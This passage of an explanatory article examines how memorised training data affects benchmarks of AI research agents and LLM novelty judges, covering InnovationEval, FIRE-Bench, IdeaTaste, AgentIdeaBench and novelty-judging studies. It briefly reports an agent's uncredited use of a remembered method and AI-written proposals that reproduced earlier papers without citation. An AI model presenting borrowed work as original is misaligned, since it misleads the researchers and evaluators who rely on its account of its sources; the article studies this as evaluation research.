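An agent that fails in the unseen condition, where it isn't given the paper, may have lacked a good idea or failed to make one work. Supplying the paper removes the first problem, so any remaining shortfall comes mainly from execution. Suppose an agent achieved none of the target's gain without the paper and 60% with it. That agent would have gained 60 points from the idea, and the other 40 would be what it could not achieve even with the idea. The split can differ between agents, since one that was worse at programming might gain almost nothing from the same paper.

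Fable 5's two runs are the cleanest comparison because they use the same model. It fell short even with the paper, so Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas remains a bottleneck, as well as having them. Part of the shortfall could come from the paper, because papers rarely record every choice made in the code. A human team working from the same paper would be a useful comparison, since it might not reproduce the full gain either.

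In the remembered condition, the agent has to recall the method, see that it suits the problem, and fill in whatever details it has forgotten. Astra got further with this than Fable 5.1. An evaluator who looked only for unusually high scores would have suspected Astra of remembering the paper but could well have missed that Fable 5.1 remembered it too.

All these results come from one target paper and only a few runs. SDPO may be unusually hard to get working, or unusually easy to describe, so another paper could produce a different pattern. Agents also vary a lot between attempts, as Garikaparthi and colleagues found, so a single failed run is weak evidence of what a model can do. The direction of the main result is probably right, because none of the models came up with anything comparable to SDPO unaided, but the exact percentages are much less certain. Owen and Bye plan to expand the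 test and repeat it.

### What FIRE-Bench found about older and newer papers

An evaluator with many target papers can also look for memory by comparing a model's scores on papers from before and after its knowledge cutoff. Wang and colleagues did this for o4-mini and GPT-5 on FIRE-Bench, where agents run their own experiments to answer a published study's question. Both models worked through an agent program called OpenHands.

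The score, called F1, combines the share of the agent's claims that agree with the paper and the share of the paper's claims that the agent reached. It runs from 0 to 100 and is high only when both shares are high. Across 30 tasks, GPT-5 averaged 37.9 and o4-mini 31.9. The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 46.7.

A simple comparison of older and newer papers could mislead, because the tasks from older papers might be easier. Wang and colleagues therefore rated each task from 1 to 3 on how much it had to be broken down, how carefully the experiment had to rule out other explanations, and how complex the analysis was. They added up the ratings to sort the tasks into easy, medium and hard, and compared older with newer papers within each level. If memory strongly influenced the results, agents should have scored higher on the older papers at every level.

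| Model and difficulty | Average F1, papers before the cutoff | Average F1, papers after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, easy | 58.9 (2 tasks) | 42.1 (5 tasks) |
| o4-mini, medium | 31.9 (5 tasks) | 33.6 (8 tasks) |
| o4-mini, hard | 15.4 (2 tasks) | 24.8 (8 tasks) |
| GPT-5, easy | 62.3 (6 tasks) | 61.6 (1 task) |
| GPT-5, medium | 44.5 (7 tasks) | 23.1 (6 tasks) |
| GPT-5, hard | 22.6 (5 tasks) | 31.0 (5 tasks) |

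The older papers scored higher in three rows and lower in the other three. Wang and colleagues see no strong sign of contamination in this result, but they say it doesn't prove there was none.

The groups are so small that a large effect of memory could go undetected. Among the larger comparisons, GPT-5's medium tasks have the most evenly sized groups, and its scores there are 21 points higher on tasks from older papers. Scores vary so widely between tasks that the standard error of that difference is roughly 12 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from zero to more than 40 points. When Wang and colleagues added ten tasks from other areas of machine learning, the difference shrank to 7 points.

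Another problem is that at least one paper counted as "after" a model's cutoff was online before it. Wang and colleagues publish a score for each task, and matching these scores to the group averages reveals how some of the papers were grouped. For o4-mini, whose cutoff is 1 June 2024, the easy papers in the "after" group include a study of how models' early errors lead to more errors. The study appeared at a conference in July 2024 but had been online as a preprint since May 2023, more than a year before the cutoff, so it could have been in o4-mini's training data.

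The same thing happened with two of the hard tasks. One comes from a study of racial bias in medical reports and the other from a study of whether models' explanations help people predict their behaviour. Both had preprints online before June 2024. Moving them to the "before" group, and using the published scores and difficulty ratings for all the hard tasks, gives averages of 26.6 for the older papers and 19.4 for the newer ones, which reverses the order in the table. With only four papers in one group and seven in the other, the new averages are weak evidence for memory, just as the old ones were weak evidence against it. But they show that the result for hard tasks depends on which publication date one uses.

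Search-time contamination was also possible, because Wang and colleagues did not block the agents from finding the papers on the web. They inspected the records of the agents' work and saw no sign that any agent had found them.

### Whether running experiments limits the effect of memory

Wang and colleagues also argue that the design of FIRE-Bench limits the effect of memory. Even if an agent's model was trained on the target paper, the agent still has to write working code, run it and draw a conclusion from the output.

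The FIRE-Bench task based on the study of racial bias in medical reports offers some evidence that a model may not use a paper's design even when the paper could have been in its training data. The study's researchers removed every indication of race from the patients' notes and then added back a single label, so that only the label differed between versions. All four agents in FIRE-Bench instead added labels to notes that still contained other clues to the patient's race. Two of them, Claude Code and OpenHands with GPT-5, scored zero, although the paper was online well before GPT-5's cutoff.

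Memory may have helped the agents little because they remembered few useful details of the papers. The need to run experiments is a less likely explanation. If the agents had remembered the papers and struggled only to carry out the research, most of their errors should have come from programming and running experiments. Wang and colleagues found that most came from planning the research and drawing conclusions, where remembering a paper's design and findings would help most.

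The Astra run tests the argument more directly, because the evaluators have good evidence that the agent remembered the method. Astra had to write and run code, but it used what it remembered to decide which code to write, and this gave it the best score of any agent without the paper's text. It still did not reach SDPO's score, and Fable 5.1 gained little from remembering the same method. Having to run experiments therefore seems to limit how much an agent can gain from memory, and the limit depends on how well the agent can carry out what it remembers.

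That limit should weaken as agents get better at programming. Wang and colleagues ran their experiments mainly in August 2025, more than a year before InnovationEval appeared. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports a more recent test on two unpublished papers, in which agents completed all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the research questions. Such an agent would benefit greatly from remembering a paper, since the paper would supply the part of the work it does badly.

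How a benchmark scores results also matters. InnovationEval scores the performance of a trained model, so an agent cannot get a high score by writing down a number it remembers from the paper. FIRE-Bench scores the agent's written conclusion, so an agent whose experiment on long inputs gave unclear results could still be marked correct for repeating from memory the published finding that accuracy is lowest in the middle of the input. Evaluators could catch this by checking each claim against the output of the agent's own experiments.

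## Memory in tasks that compare a model's ideas with later papers

In InnovationEval, the agents' commands and code helped show what they remembered. A test of idea generation leaves less evidence, because the model only has to write a short proposal. Some of these tests have models write proposals from research literature published up to a chosen date, then score the proposals against later papers. Researchers have found little sign that remembering the later papers raises a model's score, though most of their checks could have missed a small effect.

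In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) raise another objection to scoring ideas against a later paper. This method rewards a model for recovering the one direction research happened to take, so a good idea that nobody pursued gets no credit. In their benchmark, each proposal must state an observation that would prove it wrong, and judges compare proposals in pairs. Using many later papers instead of one can also reduce the problem.

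### A year of papers as the answer key

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cut off the literature in four research areas at the end of 2025: machine learning systems, code generation, automated research, and world models, which predict how an environment will change. Agents searched a fixed collection of titles and abstracts in their area and wrote proposals. *IdeaTaste* then compared the proposals with 1,136 to 5,188 papers per area from January to August 2026.

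The experiments covered six language models and four versions of the agent. The first version was given only its research area, and the second was also assigned a topic. The third was given a list of the area's most common tasks and methods, and the fourth was given a topic and access to proposals from an earlier round. Each combination of model, version and area produced 300 proposals, for a total of 28,800, and further experiments brought the total above 90,000.

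The citation score measures how much the reference lists of a proposal and a paper overlap. It divides the number of works both cite by the number that at least one of them cites. If a proposal cites 20 works, a paper cites 30 and they share 10, the overlap is 10/40, or 25%. The final score combines the average overlap between each proposal and its closest paper with the average overlap between each paper and its closest proposal.

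For the idea score, a language model summarises every proposal and paper under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. GPT-5.6 Luna then compares each paper with the five most similar proposals and records which headings they agree on. Each heading has a weight of −log₂ p, where p is the share of 2026 papers that agree with another 2026 paper under that heading, so rarer agreement counts for more. In machine learning systems, 28% of papers shared a problem with another paper and 4% shared an approach, so the weight is 1.8 for problem and 4.6 for approach.

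One of the 2026 papers adapts a world model to a changing environment by freezing it and updating a small set of added parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote two proposals on the same problem. One proposal also involved freezing the model and making small updates, and it matched the paper's problem, motivation, approach and plan. The other involved storing past observations and looking them up to make predictions, so it matched only the problem and motivation.

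Zhong and colleagues set a human level for comparison by scoring the 2026 papers against one another. The models averaged about 26% of that level on citations and 18% on ideas. When Zhong and colleagues expanded some sets of proposals to the size of the set of papers, the scores rose slowly and levelled off well below the human level.

The human level isn't a fair target for the agents, as Zhong and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers who published a paper in August 2026 could read work from earlier that year, while the agents' literature ended the previous December. Some of the human papers also continue an earlier project by the same group.

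### Whether the newer models did better

Four of the six models came out between July and September 2026 and may have trained on some of the papers used for scoring. Zhong and colleagues included them because the benchmark would otherwise cover only outdated models. For comparison, they also included two models from 2025, Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku 4.5, which could not have trained on papers that first appeared in 2026.

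The newer models matched an average of 1.68% of ideas, against 3.10% for the two older models, though they should have matched more if memory helped. The results for individual models show where this difference comes from. The last column gives the average overall rating from human reviewers, who read a sample of each model's proposals without knowing who or what had written them.

| Source of the ideas | Could it have read the 2026 papers? | Citation score | Idea score | Reviewers' rating (0–100) |
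|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | No | 3.6% | about 3.9% | 22.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 4.7% | about 2.3% | 39.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Possibly | 5.0% | 2.3% | 35.6 |
| Average of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and K2 Horizon | Possibly | 5.1% | 1.5% | 44.6 |
| 2026 papers, scored against one another | – | 18.6% | 12.3% | 49.5 |

Most of the older models' lead comes from Scout. Without it, the lead shrinks from 1.4 points to about 0.6, and Haiku is level with Gemini. The results therefore don't show that older models are generally better at anticipating research. There is still no sign that the newer models gained from memory, since none clearly beat Haiku.

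Scout's high score probably doesn't reflect good research judgment either, because reviewers rated its proposals far below all the others. Its proposals may have been more general, which would make them easier to match. Among papers on machine learning systems, the version of Scout with knowledge of only its area matched the motivation of 17.6%, compared with 1.1% for DeepSeek. If the idea score partly rewards generality, a difference between two unrelated models is weak evidence about either one's memory.

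The specific parts of a proposal are a better test for memory, because a model restating a paper would reproduce its approach and plan. In automated research, the same version of DeepSeek matched the approach of only about 3 of the 1,136 papers and the research plan of none. Scout, which could not have read any of the papers, matched about 38 approaches and 5 plans.

The task may explain why memory had so little effect. An agent in IdeaTaste starts from a research area or broad topic that thousands of papers would fit, so nothing prompts it to recall a particular one. InnovationEval, by contrast, set a problem that SDPO was designed to solve. Zhong and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence about benchmarks that give a model the target paper's own research question.

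Reviewers' ratings also bear on Wang, Yuan and colleagues' objection that proposals matching no paper may be overlooked opportunities. If they were, reviewers should have rated them at least as highly as matched proposals. Overall ratings were similar, at 37.9 for unmatched proposals and 39.2 for matched ones, but reviewers rated the unmatched ones lower on expected success (46.6 against 54.2). With 48 proposals in each group, this is modest evidence that the unmatched ideas were weaker.

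### Whether access to the literature was the limit

Zhong and colleagues conclude that access to the relevant literature is not what limits how many ideas agents match. Models whose citations were closer to those of the human papers tended to match fewer ideas. When agents had an assigned topic, most models drew on a wider range of literature than the human authors did.

This evidence is indirect because Zhong and colleagues had every agent search the same fixed collection. The pattern across models also depends heavily on Scout, which had the lowest citation score and the highest idea score. Even with a large body of earlier literature, the agents seldom reached the approaches people went on to use, but the experiment did not test how they would have done with papers from early 2026.

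*AgentIdeaBench* varies access to the literature. In its Static setting, a model reads the titles and abstracts of selected papers from a narrow subfield and then proposes one hypothesis. In the Active setting, it gets only the subfield's name and can search Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, up to ten times. Three language models rate each hypothesis from 1 to 10 on originality, impact, feasibility, clarity and specificity, with originality counting most.

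Models scored about the same in the Static setting as when they had only the subfield's name and no papers. Active search raised scores by an average of 0.34 points over Static. The strongest quarter of models gained 0.76, while the weakest quarter lost 0.18. Search made the hypotheses more feasible, clear and specific, but their originality ratings stayed about the same.

The benefit came mainly from searching itself. Models given a fixed reading list of the papers their own Active agents had found scored only 0.08 points above Static, a difference that chance could explain. Results on both benchmarks suggest that reading earlier papers is not enough to produce the central idea of a new one. But AgentIdeaBench rates the quality of ideas, not how closely they match later work, so gains on it may not carry over to a test like IdeaTaste.

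### Three checks for memory in AgentIdeaBench

Newer models scored higher on AgentIdeaBench, possibly because they remembered the recent papers used to build the tasks. To check this, AgentIdeaBench first compared dates and found that every one of these papers appeared after the knowledge cutoff of nearly all the models.

They then tested whether a model's scores depended on the time between its cutoff and the paper's date. If models remembered the earlier papers better, scores should have changed with that gap. The scores changed by about 0.01 points per year in both settings, which is indistinguishable from zero. But nearly all the papers came after the models' cutoffs, so this check included few papers that any model could have remembered.

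Finally, they asked models to reproduce each paper's background and reference list. The average overlap with the real text, measured by ROUGE-L on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.014 for backgrounds and 0.060 for reference lists. The highest overlap for reference lists, 0.17, came from the oldest model, Mistral 7B, which made up references. Across 21 models, those that reproduced more tended to have slightly lower Static scores (correlation −0.32).

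This correlation is only weak evidence that memory has no effect. With 21 models, the data are consistent with anything from a fairly strong negative correlation of about −0.66 to a slight positive one of about +0.13. Older models may also produce both more invented text and worse hypotheses, which would create a negative correlation even if memory had no effect. The sample contains so little real recall that even a large benefit from remembering a paper would be hard to detect.

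The scoring could also penalise a model for restating a paper it remembers. The models that rate originality first see related papers dated up to 31 May 2026. If a hypothesis restated a paper from April, the raters might find that paper and mark the hypothesis down as unoriginal. A benchmark that scores similarity to later papers would reward the same hypothesis.

### How much help a model needs to reach a later idea

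Wen and colleagues measure how much help a model needs to arrive at the idea in a particular later paper. They used the 87 papers from May to September 2026 that passed their recall audit.

The model being tested asks multiple-choice questions about the unknown paper and assigns a probability to each answer. A guide, Claude Fable 5, has a summary of the paper and picks the answer. If the model gave that answer a probability of p, the penalty is −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at 50% and about 1.7 bits at 30%. The process ends when a judge accepts that the model has described the paper's central object and how it works.

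The total number of bits in the guide's answers gives a lower bound on how likely the model is to produce the idea alone. For example, if the answers total 10 bits, a model choosing its own answers at random according to its stated probabilities would pick the same series with probability 2⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000.

For the median paper, Claude Fable 5.1 needed 69.9 bits, Claude Opus 5 70.4, GPT-6 Astra 71.6 and GLM-5.3 102.4. If a model needs 70 bits, its chance of producing that paper's idea without help is at least about 1 in 10²¹. The true chance could be much higher, because the guide may not have found the series of answers that uses the fewest bits. Wen and colleagues also point out that a model can have good ideas of its own even if it is very unlikely to produce a particular paper's idea.

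Models used most of the bits to identify specific concepts. When Opus 5 succeeded, it used an average of 72 bits, including 44 to find missing keywords. In one run, Claude Fable 5 had to reach the idea of SkillNet, an open library of reusable skills for AI agents. It had most of the idea after 48 bits but needed another 14 to learn that SkillNet organises its skills by how they relate to one another. This fits Zhong and colleagues' finding that models match a paper's problem much more often than its approach.

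Memory should greatly reduce the number of bits a model needs to reach a paper. A model that could recall 1,000 recent papers, and thought each equally likely to be the target, would need only about 10 bits to single one out (log₂ 1,000). Opus 5 needed about 15 bits for the fixed opening questions about the paper's field and type of contribution, so a well-remembered paper might need little more than that. Medians of about 70 bits suggest that the models were usually not picking from papers they remembered.

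But the instructions may have discouraged the models from trying. They told the model that the paper had appeared after its knowledge cutoff and that it should reason from first principles. A median can also hide a few remembered papers, so the papers with the lowest values would be worth checking individually.

Wen and colleagues found no significant relationship between a paper's date and the combined cost for Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Astra. If memory had helped with the May and June papers, some of which Astra could have read, the combined cost for those papers should have been lower. This result is useful evidence against a large effect of memory. A stronger test would be to run the same procedure on older papers that failed the recall audit and measure how far the combined cost fell.

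### Estimating the effect with an older model

Liu and colleagues used an early version of a before-and-after check in ResearchBench. They included only papers from 2024 onwards, but one of their models, DeepSeek-V3, came out in December 2024 and could have been trained on some of them. They therefore also checked performance on a stricter subset of papers that did not overlap with training data.

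The check matters more for ResearchBench than for IdeaTaste because ResearchBench's tasks point to a particular paper. In one task, a model has to put together the paper's hypothesis from its research question, background and real inspirations. Those inputs would give a model that remembered the paper plenty of clues for recalling it. The models' hypotheses earned 43% to 57% of the maximum score for covering the key points of the real one.

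As with FIRE-Bench, a lower score on the newer papers could mean either that memory helped on the others or that the newer papers are harder. An older model that has read neither group can help separate the two explanations:

memory effect = (newer model's score on earlier papers − its score on later papers) − (older model's score on earlier papers − its score on later papers)

The earlier papers must come from before the newer model's training cutoff and the later ones from after it. Suppose the newer model's cutoff is the end of March 2026 and the older model came out in 2025. An evaluator leaves out papers from April to June 2026, in case some of the newer model's training data is from those months.

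| Model | Papers from January–March 2026 | Papers from July–September 2026 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer model | 24 | 17 | 7 |
| Older model | 15 | 11 | 4 |

The newer model scores 7 points higher on the earlier papers, which could have been in its training data, than on the later ones, which could not. The older model could not have been trained on either group but still scores 4 points higher on the earlier one, so those papers are probably easier. Subtracting 4 from 7 leaves an estimated memory effect of 3 points.

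This estimate assumes that harder papers lower both models' scores by the same number of points, but they might lower them by the same proportion instead. The older model's score is 15/11, or about 1.36, times as high on the earlier papers as on the later ones. Multiplying the newer model's score of 17 on the later papers by the same factor gives about 23, so memory would explain about 1 of its 24 points on the earlier papers. An evaluator should report both estimates, especially when one model scores much higher than the other.

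Zhong and colleagues made a similar comparison for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, whose stated cutoff is March 2026. Its average idea score was 2.43% on papers from January to March and 2.21% on papers from April to August. They used the human level for the same months as the control, rather than an older model. The human level also fell, from an average of 13.1% to 12.0%, so Gemini reached 18.6% of it on the papers it could have read and 18.4% on the later ones.

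This comparison would probably have revealed frequent copying. Automated research had 380 papers from January to March, so copying one in full would raise the score by about 0.26 points. Gemini's average scores in that area differed by about the same amount, 0.27 points, between the two periods. Smaller borrowings could still go unnoticed. Human papers are also an imperfect control, because the two periods contain different numbers of papers and each human paper is scored only against others from its own period. Haiku's scores for the same two periods would be a better control.

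The older model should come from the same family as the newer one if possible. Scout would be a poor control for Gemini if the two models' proposals match papers for different reasons, because a change in the kind of papers being published could then affect the models differently. Even with a good control, knowledge of related work from the same months can look like memory of the papers themselves, as it can in a recall probe.

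Small samples are a serious problem because the estimate combines the errors in four averages. Suppose the gap between the two models' scores varies from paper to paper with a standard deviation of 30 points. With 100 papers in each period, the standard error of the estimate is √(30²/100 + 30²/100), or about 4.2 points, so an estimate of 3 points would be indistinguishable from zero. Reducing the standard error to 1.5 points would take 800 papers in each period.

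## Memory in judgements of whether an idea is new

Many systems that generate research ideas use a second language model, called a novelty judge, to decide which ideas are new. A judge that remembers the paper behind an idea may wrongly call the idea old. An old idea can also pass as new if the generating model draws on earlier work it remembers without crediting it, and the judge doesn't recall that work.

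### Ideas that look old because the judge remembers them

In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) present RINoBench, a set of 1,381 research ideas from papers submitted to ICLR 2022 and 2023, when reviewers still rated novelty on a numerical scale. They kept papers whose novelty ratings differed by at most one point, averaged the ratings and converted them to grades from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). A language model condensed each paper into a problem, an objective and an approach. The judge must predict the grade from this summary and the titles and abstracts of about 25 earlier papers.

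GPT-5, the best of seven models, scored 17.2 out of 100 on macro-F1, an accuracy score that counts all five grades equally. Giving every idea a 4 would score about 9. No model correctly gave an idea the lowest grade. The papers went online well before any of these models came out, so the models may have been trained on them.

Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, looked for signs of this in six newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, using 30 ideas from each grade. In a recall probe, Zyskind asked each model to name a work that addressed the idea, giving its title and authors, without using search. Zyskind counted an idea as recognised if the model named a work that was missing from the idea's own references and dated from the submission year or later. Separately, the models said in ordinary prose whether anyone had already studied the idea. The prompts gave the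 original submission deadline as the current date.

| Models' response | Ideas reviewers graded 5 | Ideas reviewers graded 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the idea | 72% | 33% |
| Said that someone had already studied it | 58% | 28% |

The models were most likely to call an idea old if reviewers had found it highly novel. Memory probably explains part of this. Models said someone had already studied an idea 16 percentage points more often when they recognised it, after Zyskind accounted for the reviewers' grade, the model's own estimate of the chance of prior study, and differences between models. The probe is imperfect, because it also counts a model as recognising the idea if it names the wrong paper with a late enough date.

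### Familiarity as a clue to quality

Recognition could also make a judge look better than it is. Conferences accept highly rated papers more often, and other researchers then discuss and cite them, so training data probably contains more text about them. A judge that gave high grades to familiar ideas would agree with the reviewers without assessing novelty.

Suppose a judge compares a random grade-5 idea with a random grade-1 idea and picks whichever it recognises. At the recognition rates above, it would recognise only the grade-5 idea in 48% of pairs (0.72 × 0.67) and only the grade-1 idea in 9% (0.28 × 0.33). If it guessed on the remaining 43%, where it recognises both or neither, it would be right in about 70% of all pairs.

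When Zyskind's six models graded the ideas for novelty, they ranked ideas that reviewers had graded 4 or 5 above those graded 1 or 2 in 68% of pairs, counting ties as half. Recognition alone could achieve a similar figure on the extreme grades, but the models scored 67% among ideas they recognised and 68% among the others. If they had relied on recognition, they should have done much worse within each group, where recognition can't distinguish between ideas. Some ideas in the recognised group may still have been far more familiar than others, so this doesn't rule out a smaller effect.

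Ranking ideas by whether the models said anyone had studied them gave very different results from ranking them by novelty grade. When ideas the models called "open" were counted as more novel, the highly rated idea came first in only 40% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. Memory may therefore affect what a model says about existing work more than it affects the novelty grade.

The risk is greater when researchers train a predictor on reviewers' grades, because it can learn to use any clue that correlates with a high grade. Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026), in *Think-Probe-Respond*, trained such predictors on models' internal states, the numbers a model computes as it processes an idea. These predictors had macro-F1 scores between 20.0 and 25.2, while Zyskind's, which combines models' written grades, scored 24.3. The recall probe flagged 13% of ideas for the four models used in *Think-Probe-Respond*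 and 55% for the six newer ones, so Zyskind's predictor had more opportunity to use familiarity, though neither result shows how much it did.

Reviewers' novelty ratings are also hard to separate from their view of a paper's quality. In *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, Liu and Zhai (2026) took the papers with the highest and lowest technical novelty ratings from the same two conferences and found that this division matched the accept-or-reject decision for 93.5% of them. One automated judge's scores correlated with the ratings at 0.69. The judge was supposed to compare each paper with a summary of related work, but the correlation was still 0.68 when Liu and Zhai swapped in the summary for a different, randomly chosen paper. Among accepted papers alone, the correlation was indistinguishable from zero. A judge could get results like these by spotting a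 well-written abstract, remembering a successful paper, or both.

### Checks for memory in NovBench

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested for memory more directly in *NovBench*. The models read the sentences about novelty from the introductions of 1,684 papers at EMNLP 2023, a conference on language technology, and wrote positive, neutral and negative comments. One of the benchmark's scores, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the mix of comments matches the human reviewers' mix.

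GPT-3.5, which came out before the conference, scored 0.68 without worked examples. GPT-4o scored 0.70 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.60, so the newer models gained little or nothing from any exposure to the papers in training. This is the most useful of the four checks, though a more capable older model would make a better control.

Wu and colleagues also asked models to continue sentences from the reviews, and the models answered that they were unsure how the sentences continued. This is evidence against word-for-word memory of the reviews, but a model could still have memory of the paper or its reputation. In a third check, rewording the novelty descriptions barely changed GPT-4o's score (0.677 instead of 0.680), and deleting parts of them lowered it to 0.637. Wu and colleagues read this stability as a sign that memory doesn't drive the results. But a model with memory of a paper could score just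 as stably, because it might recognise the paper from a reworded or shortened description.

The last check compared papers from EMNLP 2023 with papers from a 2020 conference. GPT-4o scored 0.58 on the older papers, but it was released after both conferences, so its training data could have included either set.

### Hiding a paper that the judge remembers

Zyskind also tested what happens when an evaluator leaves a relevant paper out of the literature that a judge reads. Zyskind took questions that published papers answer, changed one or two core parts of each, such as the method or the outcome, and kept the new version only if searches found no paper that answered it. The models then read the original paper and three others on the same topic, and said whether anyone had studied the new question.

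The correct answer was no, but 61% of the models' answers were hedged, for example by calling the question partly studied, or by calling it open while describing earlier work as having done most of it. When Zyskind replaced the original paper with another on the same topic, the share of hedged answers fell to 33%. The drop was 47 percentage points when the model could not name the original paper from memory and 14 when it could. Of the answers that named the missing paper, 81% were hedged, compared with 17% of the others.

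Some of the gap between 47 and 14 points may reflect differences between models. Replacing the paper reduced GPT-6 Astra's hedging by 52 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5's by only 12, although the two models remembered similar numbers of the 40 original papers (26 for Astra and 28 for Sonnet).

The unchanged questions are a more direct test. For these, Zyskind supplied either the paper that answered the question or only other papers on the same topic.

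| Model | Answering paper | Questions | Said plainly that someone had studied it | Answered "yes" when asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Supplied | 40 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Hidden, but remembered | 26 | 62% | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Hidden and not remembered | 14 | 14% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Supplied | 40 | 98% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Hidden, but remembered | 28 | 89% | 68% |
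| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Hidden and not remembered | 12 | 17% | 25% |

A "yes" is correct here because the paper exists. The same answer would be wrong if a benchmark asked whether anyone had published the idea before its target paper appeared. Hiding the paper from search would often fail to prevent that error.

The hidden papers affected novelty grades much less. Astra gave the studied questions an average grade of 3.42 when the answering paper was missing, slightly above the 3.27 it gave their open versions, yet it answered "yes" to 68% of the studied questions when asked directly. The grading prompt probably leads a model to compare the idea with the papers it has been given. That could help an evaluator who wants a verdict based only on the supplied literature, but it also means that the grade may not reflect a relevant paper in the model's memory.

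### Questions from papers newer than the models

To find out how models judge ideas they can't remember, Zyskind drew 40 questions from the abstracts of the highest-rated papers at COLM 2026, a conference on language models. None of the papers had a public version before July 2026. The models could search only for papers available before the conference's submission deadline, and Zyskind excluded the paper that answered each question. Each model first gave an ordinary answer, then gave a yes-or-no judgement in a new session with the papers it had found.

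| Model | Ordinary answer said plainly that the question was open | Direct judgement said that nobody had studied it | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8% | 98% | 90 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 38% | 100% | 62 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 35% | 92% | 57 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48% | 78% | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 68% | 98% | 30 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 70% | 100% | 30 |

All six models understated how open the questions were, so memory of the target paper can't be the only reason they mistake new ideas for old ones. Astra may have seen some of the papers in training, since OpenAI says a small part of its training data could date from as late as August 2026. But Astra judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, so there is no sign that it remembered the papers.

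The models' mistakes were mostly overstatements of how much related papers had done. One question was whether a language model could use a handful of someone's past decisions to predict what personal information they would share. GPT-6 Sol answered that researchers had substantially studied this, citing a paper that covered different privacy settings and used much more of each person's history. In its separate judgement, Sol put the chance of prior study at 30%. Across the COLM questions, the models claimed 43 times that a cited paper came close to answering the question, and 34 of those claims were wrong. When the models checked the papers separately, they rejected 31 of those 34 claims.

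Outright claims of prior study may be a better sign of memory than hedging, because models that had only read related papers sometimes hedged but almost never made such claims. When all six models read the same papers for each COLM question, only about 1 of their 240 answers said plainly that someone had studied it. For the top-rated RINoBench ideas, the share was 58%. The two sets differ in other ways, since RINoBench describes whole ideas and the models may also know years of follow-up work on them.

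### Borrowed ideas that pass as new

A language model has no record linking its output to the documents it was trained on. It can therefore reproduce the substance of earlier work without naming a source, as *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) explains. GPT-6 Astra's uncredited use of SDPO is one example.

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to assume that 50 AI-written research documents were plagiarised and to search for the sources. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 36 of the documents, on 12 topics that the experts knew well. The rest were 4 proposals and 10 papers that earlier projects had published as examples of their systems' work. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the sources' authors to confirm the serious cases of plagiarism.

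The earlier papers' authors confirmed the overlap in 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%. In seven, the method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and the other five combined large parts of two or three papers. Including cases in which Gupta and Pruthi couldn't reach the authors, the total was 18, or 36%. One proposal described a "resonance graph" that corresponded to the "weighted adjacency matrix" in a 2023 paper on measuring a model's uncertainty, and its other steps matched that paper too. Experts in an earlier study had not noticed the match, probably because they were rating the proposal's novelty and feasibility rather than looking for a source.

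With only 50 documents, the true share of confirmed cases could plausibly be between about 14% and 37%. Telling experts to expect plagiarism may also have made them too suspicious, and source authors lowered four of the scores by two points or more. The study included no human-written proposals for comparison, so it doesn't show how many of those would have failed the same search. The study also doesn't establish that the borrowing came from memory, because the system that wrote the 36 new proposals first retrieved papers on the topic, and the model could have copied from those.

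That system also had its own originality check, which searched for similar papers and had the model compare them with the proposal. The check discarded only about 1% of proposals. To see why such checks fail, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals, then tested whether two models could detect the copying.

| What the judge had | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
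| The proposal and its source paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and a search tool | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

The judges could usually recognise a copy when they had the original, but they often failed to find the original. GPT-4o did better from memory, possibly because it had written the disguised proposals itself. Every proposal in the test was a copy, so the results don't show how often a judge would mistake an original proposal for a copy.

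Search therefore helps an LLM judge spot borrowed ideas, because it can supply a source that the judge doesn't remember. But this may not be enough, because LLM judges also tend to favour AI-written ideas. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) found that these judges strongly preferred model-written research questions to those from real papers, while experts in the field preferred the real ones.

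### Verdicts that change with the set-up

Differences in how evaluators set up a judge can easily hide an effect of memory. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested six judges whose knowledge cutoffs fell before the ICLR 2026 submission deadline. They took 154 ideas from highly rated papers whose reviewers had praised their originality. They paired each with an idea from a rejected paper whose reviewers had disputed its originality, or with one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written from just the name of a research area. The judges had to pick the more novel idea in each pair.

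*Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* compares two prompts for judging pairs of ideas. The first told the judge that conference reviewers had found one of the ideas novel and the other not. The second asked only which idea was novel, without mentioning reviewers. On the pairs with AI-written ideas, GPT-5.4 was 52.6 points less accurate with the second prompt, and its verdict differed on 55.8% of pairs. On the pairs of human ideas, its accuracy changed by only about 7 points. Some of the reviewer-based labels may be wrong, but the paper explains that the instability in the verdicts doesn't depend on those labels, since two opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

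A 52.6-point shift is more than three times the 16-point difference that Zyskind associated with recognition. To look for memory by comparing an older judge with a newer one, an evaluator would have to give both the same prompt. Even that might not be enough, because Sternlicht and colleagues found that the same change in wording could help one judge and harm another.

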